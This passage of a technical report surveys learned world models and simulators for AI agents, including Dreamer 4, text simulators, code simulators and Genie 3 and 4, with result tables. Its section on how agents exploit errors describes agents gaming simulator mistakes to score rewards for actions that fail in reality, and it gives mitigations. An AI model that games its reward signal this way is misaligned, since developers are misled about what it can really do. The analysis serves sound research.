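### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned Minecraft

Dreamer 4 does this during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe it in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Its training data are about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, and it never touches the game until its final test. Training has three stages:

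1. One network learns to compress each frame, and another learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The developers add outputs for actions and rewards to the predictor. The policy learns to imitate the players, and the reward output learns to recognise when they have achieved a task such as mining a log.
3. The policy practises by reinforcement learning inside the predictor. It chooses actions, the predictor generates what would follow, and the reward output scores the result. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the players' behaviour, where the predictor would be less reliable.

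To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron, craft an iron pickaxe and then find diamonds deep underground, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 received these tasks one after another. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. It was the first agent trained only on recordings to find a diamond.

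Hafner and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model from Gemma 3, a Google model, on the same recordings, and Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe nearly three times as often. Imitating the players worked better with the predictor's features than with Gemma's, even before any practice inside the predictor, which improved the results further.

When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, its policy chooses actions directly, without simulating and comparing several possible futures, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did in Doom. The predictor's input covers less than ten seconds of past play at a time, so its predictions can fail to keep places and inventory items consistent. A policy trained inside the predictor can't learn to rely on information the predictor doesn't retain.

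### Early Experience: learning from one's own mistakes

Language-model agents can learn the effects of their actions without a separate predictor. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with expert demonstrations in text-based environments, such as websites and simulated households. At each state s in a demonstration, the agent proposes some actions a of its own. The environment carries them out, and the developers record each resulting state s′. The same language model then trains on

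L_world = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

before it learns to imitate the expert. If the agent enters a date in the wrong format, for example, it learns to predict the error message. Expert demonstrations would rarely contain that message, because experts rarely make the mistake. The method therefore supplies what most of the robot policies lacked, examples of different actions from the same starting point. It needs no rewards, which many websites don't provide, but it does need an environment that can return to a given state.

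In a variant called self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own actions, writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

Across eight environments, both methods generally beat imitation alone. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, learning to predict the next page raised a small Llama model's success rate from about 42 to 60 per cent. Agents trained this way were also better starting points for reinforcement learning. The agent doesn't have to write out a prediction before acting, so the benefit again comes mainly from training. But the model has learned to predict the next state for any action it is given, and a developer could prompt it for that prediction directly.

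## Language models as simulators and as controls for simulators

An agent that can predict the result of an action it hasn't taken can compare several actions before choosing one. A language model is an obvious candidate for making these predictions. Zhu points out that its training text contains many descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, and that next-token prediction teaches different things depending on what comes earlier in the text. For example, predicting that someone who finds a locked door will look for a key teaches the model something about how people act, while predicting that the door will open once the key turns teaches it something about transitions, or how actions change the state of the world.

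### Planning with predicted results

Suppose an agent has to buy black running shoes in size 9 for under $60 from an online shop. One cycle of planning might go like this:

1. The agent describes the current state: a product page, a price of $52, size 9 selected, no colour selected.
2. It proposes some actions: buy now, select black, or go back to the search results.
3. For each action, the language model writes out the page that would follow.
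4. The agent scores each action by how likely the predicted page is to lead to the right purchase.
5. It takes the action with the best score.
6. The real page replaces the predicted one. If black turns out to be sold out in size 9, the agent plans again from there.

When an action has several possible results, its score is an average:

score(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the predicted probability of the next state s′, and V(s′) is the chance of success from that state. If the model gives a 25 per cent chance that the default colour is black, buying now scores 0.25. If it gives an 80 per cent chance that black is in stock, and the purchase would then certainly succeed, selecting black scores 0.8. To look further ahead, the agent feeds a predicted page back into the model to predict the result of another action.

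### How errors build up

Predicting several steps ahead is risky because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 95 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and a wrong state never leads back to the right one. The table gives the chance that the predicted state is correct.

| Step | Predictions only | Real observation after every step |
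|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 95.0% |

If each prediction has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right after n steps without observations is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to 36 per cent by step 20. Observations stop a wrong prediction from spoiling later ones, but they don't make the model more accurate, so there is still a 14 per cent chance that at least one of three predictions is wrong. An agent can observe only the results of actions it has taken, so observations can't correct a plan it is still considering.

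The assumption of independent errors is often wrong, because a model that has misunderstood a rule will make the same mistake every time the rule applies. A model may also get a detail wrong, such as the colour of a rug, and still predict everything that matters for the task. Only a test over many steps can show how much the errors matter.

### Five text environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested language models as simulators over single steps and whole tasks. They used household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and replies from software tools (StableToolBench). They recorded 40,000 attempts by GPT-4o, including failures, in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop. They then fine-tuned two small open models to predict the environment's next response from the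 history and the latest action.

A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally the best of the seven prompted general-purpose models, with a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
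| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

The fine-tuned model's advantage probably comes partly from wording, because a correct description in different words counts as an error. Giving Claude three examples, which show the expected format as well as the rules, nearly tripled its score in TextWorld. The general-purpose models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

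In ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the simulator's scores were near-perfect, Li and colleagues gave it a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The scores therefore show that a small model can learn the rules and keep track of changes, but not that it can work out what is hidden.

To test the simulator on whole tasks, the researchers let seven agents act inside it, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate on replay by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator succeeded as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

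| Environment | Success in real environment | Success in simulator | Success on replay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

One-step accuracy predicted these results poorly. If every mismatch in TextWorld had been a real and independent error, only 18 per cent of five-step runs would have been error-free. But nine in ten of the simulated action sequences worked on replay, so most of the mismatches must have been harmless. WebShop had the higher one-step score of the two but a much lower ratio, mainly because the simulator had to invent search results. Learning how a shop's buttons work doesn't let a model deduce which products the shop has in stock.

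In that case, starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1. An agent could therefore use the real shop for searches, which are harmless, and the simulator for actions it can't undo.

The ratio compares totals, so it can hide errors that cancel out. In SciWorld, GPT-4.1 had a ratio of 1.07, meaning it did slightly better than it did in the real environment when it acted in the simulator and its actions were then replayed there. This is more likely due to chance or a lucky mix of errors than to the simulator being better than the real environment.

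### What the simulator has seen

Models needed less data to simulate environments with fixed rules. Accuracy in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld levelled off at about 20,000 recorded attempts, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters could learn most of the rules. Accuracy in WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 attempts, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 samples. In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real environment, even when the room layouts or room types were new, so the simulator hadn't just memorised particular houses.

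The simulators handled unfamiliar rooms better than unfamiliar behaviour. They were trained on GPT-4o's attempts, and GPT-4o mini, a much weaker agent, often did things that GPT-4o wouldn't. GPT-4o mini's ratio was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues then trained two SciWorld simulators on 4,000 attempts each, one on GPT-4o's attempts alone and the other on 1,000 from each of four agents. Neither set included GPT-4o mini's attempts, but its ratio rose from 0.49 with the first simulator to 0.81 with the second.

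They conclude that a simulator needs varied behaviour in its training data. This is surely right, but the rest of the experiment supports it less strongly. Across the four agents that contributed no data, average success on replay barely changed, from 33.3 to 33.7 per cent, while success inside the simulator rose from about 26 to 43 per cent. With the more varied data, the simulator therefore went from underestimating success to overestimating it. Overestimation is more dangerous for an agent that trains in the simulator, because the agent earns rewards for actions that don't work.

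### Checking an action before taking it

In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase first. The agent bought the item only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping until it had used up its allowed checks. The table gives task success for four of the seven agents.

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
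|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents did at least slightly better with checks, however many they were allowed. Most of the gains were a few percentage points, so chance may account for some of them. More checks often helped less. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator's predictions get worse after a long series of rejected purchases because its training data contains no similar histories.

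Wrong approvals limit the benefit too. Suppose an agent has the right item 30 per cent of the time when it tries to buy, and the simulator approves 90 per cent of right purchases and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the simulator approves 27 right purchases and 14 wrong ones, so 66 per cent of the approved purchases are right. More checks can bring the agent's success rate closer to 66 per cent but not above it.

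The simulator can also produce training data. In SciWorld, a new agent trained on 1,000 successful attempts from the simulator did about as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone, though it also doubled the amount of data. The method reduces the need for real data less than these results suggest, because the simulator was itself trained on tens of thousands of real attempts. It makes most sense when many agents will use the same simulator.

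An agent with access to a simulator may not use it well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language world models for general agents, cites a study by Cheng Qian and colleagues titled *Current agents fail to leverage world model as tool for foresight*.

### Simulators written as code

A language model can also write a program that makes the predictions. For a simple grid game, the program might be:

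```
def step(state, action):
    target = neighbour(state.player, action)
    if target in state.walls:
        return state
    state.player = target
    if target == state.key_position:
        state.has_key = True
    return state
```

The agent can check this program by running it on every move it has recorded and comparing the results with what happened. A mismatch points to a missing or mistaken rule, and the model then corrects the program. Once the program matches the record, the agent can easily use it to try thousands of plans. GPT-6 Astra's maze program in ARC-AGI-3 shows that a strong model can do this, but it doesn't show how often the model's programs get the rules right.

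A program's errors follow a different pattern from those in the 95 per cent example. Suppose the grid game has ice, on which the player slides until something stops them, and 5 per cent of the recorded moves are on ice. A program with no rule for ice predicts the other 95 per cent correctly. In a level without ice, it is still right after a thousand steps, because its variables don't fade or drift. In a level that starts on ice, it may be wrong from the first move. A program's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead an agent can trust it, and the agent needs to know which rules its recorded moves have tested.

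A program can also handle uncertainty exactly if its author knows the probabilities. For the coin in two boxes, it could store a probability for each box and apply the belief update from the start of this report after every light. This approach suits environments with a limited number of clear rules. It doesn't help with a shop's stock, and it is hard to apply to a 3D game where the agent must first work out the state from an image.

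When a game engine already exists, the language model can give it commands instead of writing a new simulator. Luo and colleagues describe IF:CARGO, a game in which players state rules in ordinary language. A language model translates the rules into a restricted set of commands, and the engine checks each command before carrying it out. The engine keeps the state, so a badly formed command can't corrupt the world, but a valid command that misrepresents what the player meant will still run.

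### Genie 3: generating the next frame

For scenes that nobody has programmed, the simulator has to be learned. Genie 3, in which SIMA 2 practised some of its tasks, generates a scene one frame at a time from a text description. If d is the description, f a frame and a the user's action, it draws each new frame from

p(fₜ₊₁ | f₁, …, fₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, d)

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds per frame. When the user turns left, the next frame has to show what lies to the left. If the user has been there before, the frame has to match what they saw.

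Genie 3 relies on its earlier frames to keep a scene consistent, not on a stored map or list of objects. Some other methods for generating 3D scenes store an explicit model of the space, which makes it easy to return to the same view but harder to let the scene change. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3's visual memory reaches back up to one minute, or 1,440 frames, and that its scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes. In their example, the trees beside a building look the same each time they come back into view. They also note that errors accumulate, which makes generating a scene frame by frame harder than generating a complete video at once.

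This makes hidden objects a problem. If a user watches a coin go into the left-hand box, Genie 3 can use those frames to show the coin when the lid lifts. If the user returns after five minutes, those frames are beyond its stated memory. If the scene began with both lids closed, no frame showed where the coin was, so the simulator has to generate the contents when someone looks. The contents can be plausible each time the user looks but inconsistent from one look to the next.

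Users can also change a scene by typing an event, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest using such events to create "what if" scenarios that prepare agents for the unexpected, and the abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes them as a way to model counterfactuals. The events increase the variety of situations an agent can practise in. But showing what a road looks like when a deer runs onto it is different from predicting whether a car would stop in time if the driver braked now, which has a correct answer. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give examples of generated events but don't measure how often the consequences are right.

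Parker-Holder and Fruchter also note that an agent can't necessarily make the changes that a typed event can. For example, a user could type "the chest opens" even if the agent has no action that opens it. In the demonstration with a SIMA agent, the agent sent only navigation actions. Genie 3 was not given the agent's goal, which makes it less likely that it generated scenes to fit that goal.

### Genie 4: a language model in the background

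Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026, and Google opened it to developers on 19 November, at the same 720p resolution as Genie 3 (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). According to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks the user's goal for the scene into smaller steps, monitors the frames as Genie 4 generates them, and tries to keep the steps on track. If the user asks for an unplanned change, Gemini revises the remaining steps.

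For example, a user might ask for a storm that empties a street market. Gemini could plan for the sky to darken, the awnings to flap and the shoppers to run for shelter. If the user then types that the rain has stopped, Gemini can drop the last step. The plan gives the simulation a second place to keep information, but it holds only what the language model put into it, as with the agents' written notes.

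The published limits on duration are hard to compare because they probably refer to different things. According to Gangwar, Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. This probably refers to visual memory, which was reported as one minute for Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, whereas the Genie 3 announcement gave a few minutes. The one-minute limit may apply to the public version. Both Genie 4 limits are much shorter than the missions that agents such as Lumine play.

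The product page also warns that details and objects can shift or drift. This is more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex edits, and when the user moves around the scene. An agent searching a house for a hidden object would meet at least two of these conditions.

### When the instruction contains the answer

Genie 4's product page describes an early experiment with robots in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. Google DeepMind calls this an "infinite playground" for robot simulation, but its value depends on what the captions specify.

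Suppose a robot's hand closes on a wet glass, and in reality the grip holds 30 per cent of the time. Given the motor commands, an accurate simulator would show the glass slipping in 70 per cent of runs. Given the caption "the robot lifts the glass", a simulator that follows instructions well should show the glass rising nearly every time. The two cases correspond to different distributions:

p(what happens | scene, motor commands)

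p(what happens | scene, description of the result)

Testing whether the plan would work requires the distribution given the motor commands. In another demonstration on the product page, the prompt departs from ordinary physics by asking for a robot arm that drips liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. A simulator that produces the sparks works well for a filmmaker, but for someone who wants to know what the liquid would do, the sparks are an error introduced by the prompt.

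Captioned videos could still help robots by showing what success looks like or by supplying varied scenes for training their vision. To practise gripping, a robot needs a simulator that receives its motor commands but not the planner's intended result. If a planner steers the scene toward that result, it may help the agent without anyone noticing. In the SIMA demonstration, Genie 3 did not receive the agent's goal.

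### How agents exploit errors

An agent that searches for the best result in a simulator also searches for the simulator's mistakes. Suppose an agent considers 20 actions, none of which would work, and the simulator wrongly predicts success for 5 per cent of useless actions. The chance that at least one looks successful is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

An agent that picks the action with the best predicted outcome will act on a wrong prediction 64 per cent of the time, even though the simulator is right about each action 95 per cent of the time. This error becomes more common as the agent considers more actions.

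In *From Word to World*, GPT-4o mini completed every TextWorld task inside the Qwen simulator, but only 69.4 per cent of its action sequences worked in the real game. Nearly a third of its successes therefore depended on the simulator's errors. The agent hadn't trained in the simulator, so it came across these errors without having learned to look for them. Reinforcement learning in the same simulator would have rewarded it for using them again.

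A simulator with no lasting record of a room could reward an agent for leaving and coming back. Suppose the simulator puts a key in a drawer 20 per cent of the times the agent opens it, and doesn't retain the drawer's contents once the agent leaves the room. An agent that keeps leaving and returning has a 67 per cent chance of finding a key within five tries. An agent trained this way might learn to wander in and out of rooms. Its scores in the simulator would keep rising, but the habit wouldn't help in a real house, where an empty drawer stays empty.

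Developers can limit such exploitation by keeping the agent close to behaviour in the simulator's training data, as Dreamer 4's training does, and by testing it regularly in the real environment. Keeping the program that rewards success separate from the simulator also helps. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one model predicted both the next state and whether the task was complete, so a single mistake could produce both a false state and a reward for reaching it.

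### What a usable interface needs

A simulator used to support decisions has to respond to the specific action proposed, stay consistent over time, represent its uncertainty accurately, and be correctable using real observations.

Calibrated uncertainty is the least tested of these, and exact-match scores can discourage it. In the two-box example, the coin is in the left box with a probability of 0.69 after one light on the right. A calibrated simulator should show the coin in about 69 of every 100 runs in which the agent lifts the left lid. A simulator that always shows the likelier result matches reality 69 per cent of the time. The calibrated one matches only when its random draw agrees with the real outcome, which is 0.69² + 0.31², or 57 per cent of the time. The overconfident simulator scores higher, but it gives an agent that relies on it no reason to wait for another light.

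A fairer score uses the stated probability p instead of a single drawn result. If y is 1 when the coin is there and 0 when it isn't, the penalty is (p − y)². The average penalty is 0.21 for stating the true probability of 0.69, and 0.31 for the overconfident answer of 1. If a simulator only draws results, researchers can estimate p by running it many times from the same point and counting the outcomes.

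The table applies the four requirements to the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Responds to actions | Consistent over time | Honest uncertainty | Corrected by observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model fine-tuned to predict text | Yes, for behaviour like that in its training data | Good with fixed rules, poor in an online shop | Not measured | Yes: real text joins the history |
| Program written by a language model | Yes, where its rules are right | Yes: variables keep their values | Only if the program includes probabilities | Yes: a mismatch exposes a wrong rule |
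| Genie 3 | Yes for movement, less for handling objects | Visual memory of about a minute | Not measured | Not shown |
| Genie 4 with Gemini | Yes, but captions may dictate the result | Up to two minutes, with some drift | Not measured | Gemini checks the generated scene, not a real one |

In the last entry in the table, Gemini watches the scene and revises its plan. This corrects differences between the plan and the simulation, but the two could agree perfectly and both be wrong about the world. A user can start a Genie 4 scene from an image, so a developer could restart it from a new photograph of a real room. But a photograph of two closed boxes doesn't show which one holds the coin, and the restart would discard the history needed to locate it.

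Code is the best simulator for games and software with clear rules, provided a model can write it, because the agent can inspect and test each rule. Fine-tuned text simulators are reasonable when there are too many rules to write down and the agent can look up facts it can't predict. Learned visual simulators are much more varied and realistic than either, so they are useful for practice, but their published results don't yet justify trusting them to compare the consequences of two similar actions.

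### Acting well and answering "what if"

Li and colleagues used the same seven models as agents and as simulators, so their results let us compare how well each model acts with how well it predicts, though they didn't set out to test whether the two go together. The table gives each model's results in ALFWorld without fine-tuning.

| Model | Tasks completed as an agent | Correct predictions, no examples | Correct predictions, three examples |
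|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7% | 45.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% | 50.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 44.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.2% | 43.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.2% | 42.6% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 64.7% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.0% | 35.1% | 67.1% |

GPT-5 was the best agent but, when given no examples, the worst simulator. GPT-4o mini completed fewer than one task in ten and GPT-4.1 completed two thirds, yet they predicted the next state about equally well. The comparison is imperfect because exact matching penalises unusual wording, and the simulators received a full description of the house while the agents had to search it. It is still good evidence that a model's skill at acting is a poor guide to how accurately it predicts when asked to.

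This is compatible with the theorem that a sufficiently capable agent's choices encode transition probabilities. A model's choices may reflect how often a drawer sticks even if the model can't report that frequency. The model may also answer questions about drawers correctly without those answers affecting its choices.

Developers can train one model both to act and to predict the results of its actions. *VAGEN* (2025) describes a method for vision-language agents that act over several turns. At each turn, the agent writes down its estimate of the current state and its prediction of the next one. Reinforcement learning rewards it for the accuracy of both and for completing the task. The method first estimates the value of a whole turn, then divides the credit among the tokens in it, so that a good prediction early in a long task still gets credit despite the thousands of tokens that follow.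 *VAGEN* reports significantly better task performance and visual reasoning, though in a limited range of models and environments. The training needs access to the true state, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

These rewards cover only the action that the agent goes on to take. An agent could therefore become very good at predicting the results of sensible moves without knowing what foolish ones would do, and "what if" questions are often about moves that the agent has rejected. Researchers could test this directly in a simulator that can return to a saved state. They could stop a policy in the middle of a game, ask it to predict the results of ten different actions, then carry out each one from the same saved state. Scoring the chosen action separately from the nine rejected ones would show whether the policy can predict what its actions do or only how its own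 play usually continues.
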